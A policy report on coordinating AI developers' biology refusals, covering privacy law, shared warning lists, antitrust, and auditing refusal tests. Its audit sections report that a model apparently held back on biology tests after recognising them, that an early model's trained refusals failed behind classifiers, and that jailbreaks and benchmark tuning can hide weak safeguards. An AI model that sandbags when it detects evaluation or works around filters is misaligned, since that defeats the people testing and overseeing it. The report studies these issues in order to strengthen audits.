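Britain has kept most of these rules. A 2025 law added a list of "recognised legitimate interests", including preventing crime and protecting national security. An organisation relying on one of these does not have to weigh its interests against the individual's, but it must still show that sharing is necessary. British law expressly treats alleged offences as criminal-offence data, so a developer could not avoid the stricter rules by calling its accusation a suspicion.

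The United States has no general federal privacy law, although California and other states have their own. The federal Stored Communications Act generally bars the providers it covers from disclosing the contents of communications, with exceptions for consent and some emergencies. It gives them more freedom to share other account records with private companies. It is unsettled how far the Act covers conversations with a chatbot. If it does cover them, a developer could more easily share a suspected user's account details with a rival than the conversations that raised the suspicion.

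Protecting research secrets is another reason not to share conversations. A drug company's prompts may contain compounds it has not patented, and some AI developers have their own interests in drug discovery. Alphabet, for instance, owns both Google DeepMind and the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Trade secret law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A laboratory would find it harder to show that it had taken those steps if its contract let one AI company pass its prompts to another. Contracts should therefore state what a developer may share in a warning and exclude research content. Sharing customer information between rivals also raises questions under competition law.

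### The counter-terrorism hash database

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) has for years run a database through which its members, including social networks and other technology companies, share hashes of terrorist images, videos and documents. At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025 but is not listed among the members using or joining the database.

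When a member finds a terrorist video that meets GIFCT's criteria, it can add the video's hash to the shared database. Other members that find a matching video decide what to do under their own policies. Members do not share user data through the database, and companies must have a way to hear users' appeals before they can join.

AI developers could copy most of these rules, but a warning about a person is harder to check than a video. A platform that finds a matching video can watch it, whereas a developer that matches a hashed email address can review only that person's account, while the evidence remains with the company that sent the warning. The developer might see nothing suspicious in the account and still feel pressure to close it.

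A shared list may also receive little checking. By the end of 2025, GIFCT members had given feedback on about 2% of the hashes in its database. Almost all of the feedback was positive, which could mean that the database is accurate or that members rarely look for mistakes. A list of people would need a mandatory second review.

Shared lists also tend to grow. GIFCT's database at first covered material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, then expanded in 2019 to attackers' own videos and later to manifestos and branded propaganda. Each addition had a reasonable purpose. GIFCT has since written a new confidentiality agreement to prepare for sharing other kinds of information, according to its *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts*. Developers that started a list for biological weapons could face similar pressure to add other suspected misuse. They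 should have to publicly announce and justify any extension.

Companies also hold most of the power at GIFCT. GIFCT (2025) describes a board of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, advised by an independent committee of academics, officials and civil society representatives. Members have since elected Discord and Twitch to the board. VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* explains that outside researchers have helped to review the database's criteria and recommended improvements. Outside advice may be enough for a database of videos, but an independent body should be able to remove a person from a shared list of users without the companies' permission.

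A government could run the exchange instead. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where AI developers, data centre operators and national security agencies share information about threats. Officials may know things about a suspect that companies do not. But a scientist on a government's list could face consequences much more serious than losing a chatbot account, especially if she lives abroad and has little access to American courts. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to regulatory duties.

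### When a warning is wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce a list of mostly innocent people. Suppose 100,000 people use a model for biology and ten of them want to build a weapon. A detector that catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag nine malicious users and about 1,000 innocent ones. If human reviewers then clear 98% of the innocent users and none of the malicious ones, about 20 of the 29 people left on the list will be innocent.

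These numbers are invented, but real attackers are probably at least as rare, so a developer should not share an identifier based only on a classifier's alert. A reviewer should first confirm specific facts and record how confident the company is. The recipient should then make its own decision, as banks do.

Someone who loses access because of a warning should normally learn about the warning, who sent it and how to challenge it. But immediate notice could help an attacker destroy evidence, and the GDPR allows an exception where notice would seriously undermine the purpose of using the data. Developers could delay notice for a fixed period and require an independent reviewer to approve any extension.

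The reviewer who hears an appeal needs to see the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe reviews disputes over social media platforms' decisions. Where it could review the content, it overturned around two-thirds of decisions about restricted goods and services, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). People mostly appeal against decisions they think are wrong, so the error rate across all decisions is probably much lower. But the result shows that platforms' own checks miss many mistakes that an outside reviewer can find. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* recommends independent oversight, a way for people to challenge wrongful account suspensions, and limits on stored data and bulk downloads.

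If an appeal succeeds, the sender must also tell every company that received the warning. The GDPR generally requires an organisation to tell recipients when it corrects or deletes personal data. Developers not covered by the GDPR could adopt the same rule by contract, and could make each warning expire after, say, a year unless a reviewer renews it. A warning should also expire once the sender no longer has the evidence for it. Anthropic by default keeps data from its Mythos models for only 30 days, so it would have to preserve the relevant records when it sent a warning. Otherwise, the accused researcher would have no evidence to contest.

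## Would competition law allow rivals to agree on refusals?

A developer that decides on its own to refuse a virologist's request is usually within its rights, because competition law generally lets a company choose what to sell and to whom. If several developers agree to refuse her, she can no longer take her question to a competitor, and competition law exists largely to protect her ability to do that. Lawyers call this kind of agreement among rivals a group boycott.

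A shared refusal policy has a different aim from the classic boycott, in which established companies cut off a smaller rival's supplies to drive it out of business. Developers would turn away people who might build a weapon, and would lose some sales by doing so. But they would also turn away honest researchers, some of whom compete with the developers' own biology projects, and the policy could burden small developers more than large ones.

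### How American courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the Supreme Court reads this as a ban on unreasonable restraints only, and that courts identify these in two ways.

Some agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without examining their effects because they consider such agreements reliably harmful. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason. The challenger must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, and the challenger can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Which of the two standards the court applies often decides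 the case. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output, which is illegal per se if restricting output is its only purpose. A shared refusal policy is narrower, since each company could still build and release models at its own pace, but it would limit what those models do for customers.

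### Cases that pull in different directions

In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer of gas burners sued the American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and rival manufacturers. The association had twice refused the company's burner a seal of approval. The company alleged that its rivals influenced the tests and that utilities would not supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court did not decide whether these claims were true, but held that, if they were, the refusal to supply gas was illegal per se.

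The ethics code at issue in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous buildings, but the US Supreme Court refused to consider whether less competition would make the public safer. Under the rule of reason, companies may argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful.

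The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), where a buying cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers had expelled a member without a hearing. It held that the expulsion was not illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. Many groups need membership rules to work, and an expelled shop could often buy its supplies elsewhere.

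*Allied Tube* (1988) shows how rivals can misuse a safety standard. A private association was about to approve plastic conduit for electrical wiring in its widely adopted code. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it failed by 394 to 390. The Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, but accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure stops companies using them to suppress rival products.

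### What the cases mean for the four forms

Common categories carry the least legal risk because a company that labels a request "dual-use" remains free to answer it. *Professional Engineers* poses little difficulty, since the companies have not agreed to compete less. *Allied Tube* would still matter if a few large developers wrote definitions that suited their own classifiers and disadvantaged a competitor's.

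A common minimum carries more risk, because developers would be agreeing not to supply certain answers. The closest precedent may be *Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), in which dentists jointly refused to send patients' X-rays to insurers. The Supreme Court declined to call this illegal per se, because it reserved that label mainly for cases where powerful companies pressure suppliers or customers not to deal with a competitor. It still found the agreement unlawful and rejected the dentists' argument that insurers might make unsafe decisions from X-rays alone. A court might similarly apply the rule of reason to a common minimum but reject pandemic prevention as a defence.

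Developers have two better arguments. The first is that an agreement not to assist crimes takes away no lawful business, and federal law already makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon or knowingly help a foreign state or an organisation to do so. That argument covers explicit requests for a weapon, but not an ambiguous question from a vaccine maker. The second is that an agreement could increase what customers receive. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology on Fable 5 so that it could release the model sooner. If a tested minimum standard shared by developers gave them the confidence to block less, researchers would get more help. Both arguments support an agreement to refuse a short list of extreme requests better than a broad ban on dual-use work.

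Shared vetting could benefit competition. A new developer could serve vetted biologists without building its own review department, and researchers could switch companies without applying again. But if every leading developer accepted only one issuer's credential, a biotechnology company that failed that issuer's review would be shut out, much like the burner manufacturer without a seal. Under *Northwest Stationers*, a court would ask whether the participants together controlled something the company needed to compete, and capable models could qualify. Each developer should therefore remain free to approve an applicant through its own checks.

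For shared warnings, the legal risk depends on what recipients promise to do. Telling a competitor about a new jailbreak reveals little about prices or customers. A warning about a named user reveals a customer, but the recipient can still decide for itself how to respond. If all recipients promised to ban anyone whom another company reported, that would be a boycott, and an honest scientist who was banned would have a much stronger claim against them. *Professional Engineers* suggests that their good intentions would be a weak defence.

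### European and British law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Such an agreement is still allowed if the companies prove that it brings economic or technical progress, that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction is indispensable, and that enough competition remains.

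A safety label that keeps out competitors can also breach European competition law. Belgian appliance makers and water suppliers set up a conformity label for washing machines and dishwashers that independent importers could not get. In 1983 the Court of Justice upheld the European Commission's finding of a breach, even though the label was partly meant to protect drinking water.

A shared rule should set a minimum, not a maximum, as a 2021 European Commission decision shows. The Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million but did not fine Daimler, which had revealed the cartel. Developers would run a similar risk if they agreed not to exceed a shared safety standard, or not to refuse anything beyond a shared list.

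The Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal agreements (those between competitors) explain how it applies Article 101. They do not cover AI refusals specifically, but several chapters are relevant.

| Form of coordination | Closest part of the 2023 guidelines | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Common categories** | Technical standards are usually acceptable if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply and access is fair | Large developers could dominate the drafting |
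| **Common minimum** | Companies may bind themselves to a sustainability standard if they can exceed it and meet other conditions | Biosecurity may not count as sustainability |
| **Shared vetting** | The conditions for standards favour open access on fair, non-discriminatory terms | An issuer that shuts out one applicant everywhere |
| **Shared warnings** | Companies may keep a database of suppliers with unsustainable practices if no one has to stop buying from them | Customers' identities can be commercially sensitive |

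One condition for a sustainability standard is that either the participants' combined market share is no more than 20% or the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. The leading developers would probably exceed 20% of any market for capable general-purpose models, so they would have to show that refusals did not significantly reduce quality for customers. An agreement that does not meet all the conditions is not automatically illegal, but developers would have to assess it in full.

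The guidelines are also lenient on agreements that only ensure compliance with precise duties in binding international treaties. Developers could cite the ban in the Biological Weapons Convention, but that treaty binds states and does not specify which questions a chatbot must refuse. It would therefore support only the most clear-cut refusals in a shared minimum policy.

Article 101 leaves more room for a safety argument than *Professional Engineers* does. The Commission will consider benefits to society if the affected consumers form a substantial part of those who benefit, and almost everyone benefits from avoiding a pandemic. Developers would still have to show that the benefit is real, and the evidence on uplift does not yet justify restricting ordinary virology. Developers would also struggle to show that every broad refusal was indispensable.

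The UK's Competition Act 1998 likewise prohibits restrictive agreements and allows exemptions on similar conditions, and the Competition and Markets Authority issued its own guidance in 2023. Ministers can also exclude agreements from the prohibition for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy, as they did for supermarkets during the Covid-19 pandemic. They could use that power for biosecurity, but have not announced any plan to do so.

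### Routes under existing law

The simplest legal route is for an outside group to publish a standard and for each developer to adopt it separately. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one expert suggests that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety concerns under current law. Developers could already adopt SecureBio's tiers this way. They would have to avoid promising each other to comply, because a court could infer an agreement from such promises even if no one signed anything. But without those promises, a developer that began to lose customers could immediately drop the standard.

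An independent body could go further by setting rules, testing models and approving issuers. Independence reduces the danger seen in *Allied Tube*, but courts can treat a body's rules as an agreement among its members if the members control it. The brokerage regulator FINRA, on which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly want to model their standards body, works within federal securities law under government supervision. A private AI body would have no such legal backing. Under a 2004 law, standards organisations that notify the government are guaranteed to be judged under the rule of reason and are liable only for actual losses, but the law does not protect the companies that take part.

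Developers can also ask the US Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan before they carry it out. According to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026), the department restarted its business review letters on 8 July after issuing none since 2021. Companies describe their plan and hand over all relevant data, and the department replies by stating whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Reviews used to take three to six months and may now take longer because the department has fewer staff. A letter does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, and the department can reconsider if the facts change. Developers that expect to revise their refusal rules regularly should therefore describe the revision process in the request as well as the initial rules.

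Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, said in September that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that none had asked for one at that point. No developer has since announced requesting a review letter for biology refusals.

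General guidance would save companies from asking regulators about every plan. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. They opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026), but have announced no replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to include safe harbours for AI safety and security work in any new guidelines.

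Woodward said the administration was considering updating a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which both agencies told companies that properly designed sharing of technical information about threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. A biology version could cover jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. The 2014 statement would be a poor model for a common minimum for refusals, because it concerned sharing information, not agreeing to withhold a service.

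### Whether developers need an exemption

Developers disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a narrow one. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports. That exemption would be far broader than an agreement on biology refusals would need.

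Antitrust officials have been sceptical of an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the largest developers from challengers. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under the previous administration, told The Verge that genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Most experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance.

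The case for legislation is that legal uncertainty already discourages useful cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, who testified that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to detect distillation, the copying of a model's abilities through its answers. They had not discussed how to counter it. Guidance would not remove this fear completely, because private plaintiffs and states could still sue. The article is not neutral, because it was written by people who work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised on the bill it recommends. But Meserole's testimony describes a real effect on the organisation that would be the obvious channel for biology warnings.

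That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would create an exemption for work on several AI risks, including the risk that AI could "substantially facilitate" the development or deployment of a biological weapon. It would affect the four forms unevenly.

The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance about a covered risk, provided they acted in good faith and for no other significant purpose. This would protect shared categories and warnings. Recipients would need controls to stop staff from using the information for anything else. The exchange provision does not permit boycotts, so it would not cover a requirement to ban every reported user.

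A separate provision would let companies agree to limit a model's deployment or use if they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. A shared minimum policy on refusing the highest-risk topics could fit this wording. A wide block on dual-use biology would be harder to defend, because companies would have to prove that reducing a covered risk was their exclusive purpose. Even if they proved this, the government could seek an injunction by showing that the agreement was likely to increase the risks overall.

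Shared vetting is a poor fit for the bill because its main attraction for researchers is that they would not have to apply to every company, and saving them time is not a security purpose. Developers could argue that one thorough review also keeps out more attackers, but they might have to rely on ordinary antitrust law for anything that argument does not cover.

The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July. Bloomberg reported in September, citing a person familiar with the matter, that it had become part of an annual defence bill (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*). The House has passed its version, but the Senate had not begun debating its own by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that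 lawmakers were still seeking additions to the year-end bill at the start of December. Developers therefore cannot rely on the exemption yet.

The existing competition-law exemption for cybersecurity would not cover an agreement to refuse dangerous biology questions. The 2015 law that created it covers only threats to computer systems, and it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

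Congress has already approved one route through the Defense Production Act, which lets the government bring competitors together in voluntary agreements for national defence and gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for actions taken under them. Officials must supervise the process, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. In June 2026 President Trump invoked it for munitions, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

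No one has announced an agreement of this kind for AI and biology. Biodefence is close enough to national defence to make one plausible, and government supervision would reduce some worries about a private cartel. But foreign developers and laboratories might not want American defence officials to oversee the rules for their research, and the agreement would not protect companies from European or British competition law.

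### Small developers and small laboratories

Safety work takes up a larger share of a small developer's revenue. If testing, classifiers and vetting cost $2 million a year, that is 20% of revenue for a company that earns $10 million, but 0.02% for one that earns $10 billion. Small companies also have less say in the rules. Just Security notes that no start-ups belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that smaller technology companies have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest ones. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the critical newsletter aicentral, argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it.

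The proposed exemption would require the Justice Department to keep companies' notices of joint restrictions confidential, so a start-up might not learn that its larger rivals had agreed on a rule that affected it. Developers could solve much of this problem by publishing the rule themselves.

Shared rules can also help new companies, as they have in DNA synthesis. But a start-up should not be exempt from the shared minimum just because it is small, since an attacker needs only one capable model. A fairer approach would apply the minimum according to what a model can do, charge for tests according to revenue, and give small developers votes on the rules.

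For laboratories, the main harm is unequal access to a research tool. A large drug company that passed shared vetting could work faster than a small competitor that failed it and so could not get restricted answers from any leading model. Courts would take a legal claim by the rejected company more seriously if it could show that it could not compete without access.

Supporters of the policy can reply that most biology work does not need the restricted answers, and that some researchers should not have them. This argument is persuasive for the highest-risk topics, which the policy would withhold from large and small laboratories alike. For ordinary dual-use research, a developer should not treat a laboratory's revenue, fame or existing contract as evidence of safety.

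### When the gatekeeper has its own drug programmes

Anthropic decides which organisations can use Mythos with lighter biology safeguards, and it also does biology research itself. On 30 June it announced its own pre-clinical drug programmes, which cover research before human trials and focus on neglected diseases (CNA). By September it had opened a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Claude will control robots (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*).

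An applicant for Mythos could therefore be working on the same disease as Anthropic. The company might delay or reject her application, or use it and her retained prompts to learn her plans. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has misused its position in these ways, but applicants cannot independently confirm that it hasn't.

Anthropic says it is not "competing with pharma and biotech companies". Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said the programmes cover diseases that those companies might not find attractive. A spokesperson also said the new laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Deutscher suggests that Anthropic may license its discoveries to drug companies instead of selling medicines itself, in which case those companies would be its partners. Anthropic also earns money from approved researchers, so it has a commercial reason to admit them.

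These replies are reassuring for large drug companies, but less so for the universities, non-profits and small firms that study neglected diseases. These groups can compete with Anthropic for patents, grants and scientific credit even if no one expects large profits. A company can also change its plans and use its laboratory for a different purpose.

Under a shared scheme, Anthropic's judgement could affect a competing scientist's access to every company's models. Anthropic should therefore keep staff who work on its drug programmes away from applications and customers' prompts, and let an outside reviewer decide applications from competing researchers. An issuer should require the same of any developer with a commercial interest in an applicant's field, including Google DeepMind, whose sister company Isomorphic Labs develops drugs.

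## How could outsiders check that developers keep to the policy?

A developer that joins a shared refusal policy promises that its public model will refuse what the policy says it should, that its vetted users will get only what their tier allows, and that it will act on revoked credentials and on warnings from other developers. Anyone with an account can test the public model. The other two promises are hard to check without the developer's help, because only approved users see the less restricted answers and only the developer knows what it did with a warning.

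### SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its public release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, compares versions of the model with different safeguards. One test measured whether the model, working as an agent, would help a user get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Any common minimum for refusals would probably cover such requests.

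| Version tested | Biological safeguards in place | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Early version, classifiers off | Trained refusals only | 2.1% |
| Updated version, classifiers off | Trained refusals only | 100% |
| Three production versions | Trained refusals and classifiers | 100% |
| "Railfree" version | None | 0% |

The early version's result was surprising because OpenAI's previous pre-release models, with their classifiers off, had refused every such request. In some cases the early version replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio warns that a user could still apply that help to a harmful sequence.

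SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October and received updated versions from OpenAI on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. The production versions refused throughout because their classifiers blocked the requests. A tester with access only to those versions would have recorded a perfect score and missed that the trained refusals behind the classifiers had almost completely failed.

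Such a failure matters most for trusted access, because a developer may switch off classifiers for vetted users. If OpenAI had given an approved laboratory the early version without classifiers, very little in the model would have stopped a malicious insider from getting this help. The same would have been true for a member of the public who got past the classifiers.

The model could also have given competent help. The railfree version scored 69.8% on the same test, slightly below its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 72.8%. On a set of difficult virology questions, the early version scored about 61% on those it answered, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

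### What a test result has to state

A refusal rate means little unless the tester says which safeguards were on. SecureBio commits to disclosing which configurations it could use for each test, and it asks developers for model versions without safety filters or safety training.

Test scores also depend on which tools a model can use. On 30 October OpenAI lowered one of SecureBio's published scores for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The model had used web search during the test, while the models it was compared with had not.

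Test results can also depend on the tester's account. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Someone who sends hundreds of alarming prompts from one account might trigger that setting and then get more refusals than a new customer would. Testers could spread their prompts over several accounts, or ask the developer how its systems had classified them.

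Results also go out of date. When SecureBio reran BioTIER, it found that Grok 4.7's refusal rate on restricted prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% between early October and early November. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 56.7% of harmless prompts on 5 November, up from 37.3% a week earlier, while still refusing nearly all the restricted ones. Both changes came from the filters around the models. A certificate issued at launch would have been out of date for both models by mid-November.

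A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a document on the model's risks and safeguards, reports more signs of this than in GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that the model held back on biology tests for this reason. This is his interpretation of mixed scores, and it concerns ability more than refusals. But a model that refuses because it recognises a test may not refuse a real attacker, so some test prompts should look like ordinary use.

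### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a model refuses all 249 of the highest-risk prompts in BioTIER. It may still fail on some prompts of the same kind. If it answers each independent prompt with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

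For 249 prompts, the bound is about 1.2%. Dividing three by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answer, so showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

| Prompts, all refused | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that at least one of 100 new attempts succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | Over 99% |
| 249 | 1.2% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

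A clean result on 249 prompts is weak reassurance, as the last column shows. A model that fails 1.2% of the time would probably give a persistent user at least one dangerous answer in 100 independent attempts. One dangerous answer among the 249 prompts raises the bound to about 1.9%, and a tester who sees one failure needs about 4,700 prompts to show a failure rate below 0.1%.

Testers learn less from repeating a prompt than from writing a new one, because a model that has refused a prompt nine times will probably refuse it again. Ten attempts at each of 249 prompts produce 2,490 answers, but a standard correction divides that total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. If the correlation is 0.5, the 2,490 answers give about as much information as 450 independent ones.

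An auditor would need far fewer test prompts to catch a developer that ignored the policy than to certify that another followed it almost perfectly. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. A few hundred prompts are more than enough to show that a model with a 66% refusal rate falls short of a 90% standard.

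### Attackers do not choose prompts at random

The bound applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. BioTIER's single questions cover a list of topics, whereas an attacker tries different wordings, languages and attachments until something works. A model that refused all 3,000 test prompts could still comply with almost every request from an attacker who has found a jailbreak.

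Adding more prompts of the same kind to a refusal test does not show how well safeguards resist determined attackers. Testers also need specialists who try to break the safeguards, and should report how long the specialists spent and what access they had. Another developer would learn more about this resistance from a finding that three experts failed to get through in 200 hours than from a refusal rate, although a fourth expert might still succeed. In its own tests, OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

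### Secret tests

Developers who know a test can also train towards it, even without intending to cheat. Published test prompts can end up in training data by accident, or engineers may adjust a classifier until its score improves without checking whether it catches similar requests worded differently.

LatchBio found that a later version of Grok 4.6 was much better at detecting malicious intent in biological work than the versions it had tested before. The new version wrongly refused no harmless tasks and performed as well as before in other areas of biology, which suggests a real improvement. But testers would need new tasks to rule out that the developer had tuned the model to the benchmark. They would also need new tasks to rule this out for the corrected GPT-6.2 Astra, which refused everything on the test that had exposed its fault a week earlier.

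SecureBio can detect such tuning with the prompts it holds back. If a model refuses 99% of the shared prompts but only 85% of the secret ones, the developer has probably fitted its safeguards to the shared set. SecureBio also plants distinctive strings of text in its tests so that it can search for leaks. It reports only overall scores, so that developers cannot work on individual tasks, and bars developers from training on any part of a test.

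Test prompts are hard to keep secret from a developer, because testing a model on the developer's servers means sending the prompts there, where the developer could read them. The tester could run the model on her own computers instead, but developers rarely hand over the parameters of their best models.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test a model without the developer seeing the tester's prompts or the tester seeing the model. It uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory. The chip holds a secret key from the factory and uses it to sign a fingerprint of the running software. The developer and the tester each check that fingerprint against software they have agreed on. The developer then uploads the model and the tester uploads the prompts. The enclave runs the test, releases the overall scores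 and shuts down.

An early trial in 2024 used only GPT-2, a small, long-outdated model, and five rows of biology data from the UK's AI Safety Institute. In the new pilot, Trask and colleagues tested a proprietary Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on private safety prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own prompts.

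The method works only if the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude. In this pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the testers' protection against Google depended on the chip makers and on the software that both sides had checked. A biology test should preferably use a cloud company with no stake in the result.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle. *Attestable Audits* (2025) found that running a compressed model in an enclave doubled the cost, but Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5% for enclaves on newer graphics chips.

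An enclave test does not prove that the public gets the tested model. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes that the server answering customers compute a fingerprint of the model's parameters and include it in a signed report. A customer or auditor could then confirm that the parameters match those that passed the test.

For biology refusals, the parameters are only part of what needs checking. GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI released to approved organisations on 30 October, has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, so both would produce the same fingerprint. But it refused 9.4% of questions on a test of hazardous biology knowledge, compared with 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The signed report would also have to cover the classifiers, the developer's instructions to the model and the user's access settings, and would need renewing whenever any of them changed.

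### Checking what vetted users receive

GPT-Rosalind-6 also shows why testing the public model cannot establish whether a developer follows the policy for each user tier. Auditors would need test accounts at every tier. They could send the same prompts from a public account, a verified researcher's account and an approved project's account, and compare the answers with the policy.

OpenAI's system card states that trusted access "remains specific to the approved domain and use". An auditor could test this using an account approved for work on an animal vaccine. She could ask for help with the pathogen named in the approval, and then with a different one. The model should help with the first request and decline the second. A developer could also break its promise by refusing work it had approved.

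Developers could treat accounts they had created for an auditor with special care. Auditors could instead apply under invented identities, as mystery shoppers do, which would also test the vetting. This would normally break the terms of an access programme, so the auditor would need advance permission from someone senior who did not tell the reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

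Auditors could also draw a random sample of vetted users' real requests, which, unlike test prompts, would show how people use the programme. If an auditor reads 300 of them and finds no answer outside its user's scope, the rate of such answers is probably below 1%. This is good evidence about routine compliance, but it provides almost no evidence about rare abuse. If ten requests in 100,000 were part of a weapons project, a sample of 300 would have about a 3% chance of including one.

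An auditor would have to read confidential research to check that developers keep to the policy. The auditor could work inside the developer's or customer's secure systems and take away only counts. Drug companies could also insist on an auditor with no clients among their competitors.

### Logs that show when someone has changed them

An auditor checking whether developers act on revocations needs to know what happened and when. A developer's ordinary records are weak evidence because its staff can edit them.

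A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect changes to a developer's records. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 41 records that a developer received notice of a revoked credential at 10:00, and entry 42 records that it accepted the same credential at 10:20. If someone deletes entry 41, the hash in entry 42 no longer matches the entry before it. The developer could still hide the deletion by rewriting every later entry, so it must regularly send the latest hash to an outside body, which can then detect the rewrite.

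Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) propose a log of this kind for RAND in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*. It is meant to let DNA suppliers and regulators trace how someone designed a sequence across several tools. Special hardware would sign the records so nobody could later deny having made them. The proposal covers specialised design tools, but a chatbot developer could record credential checks in the same way.

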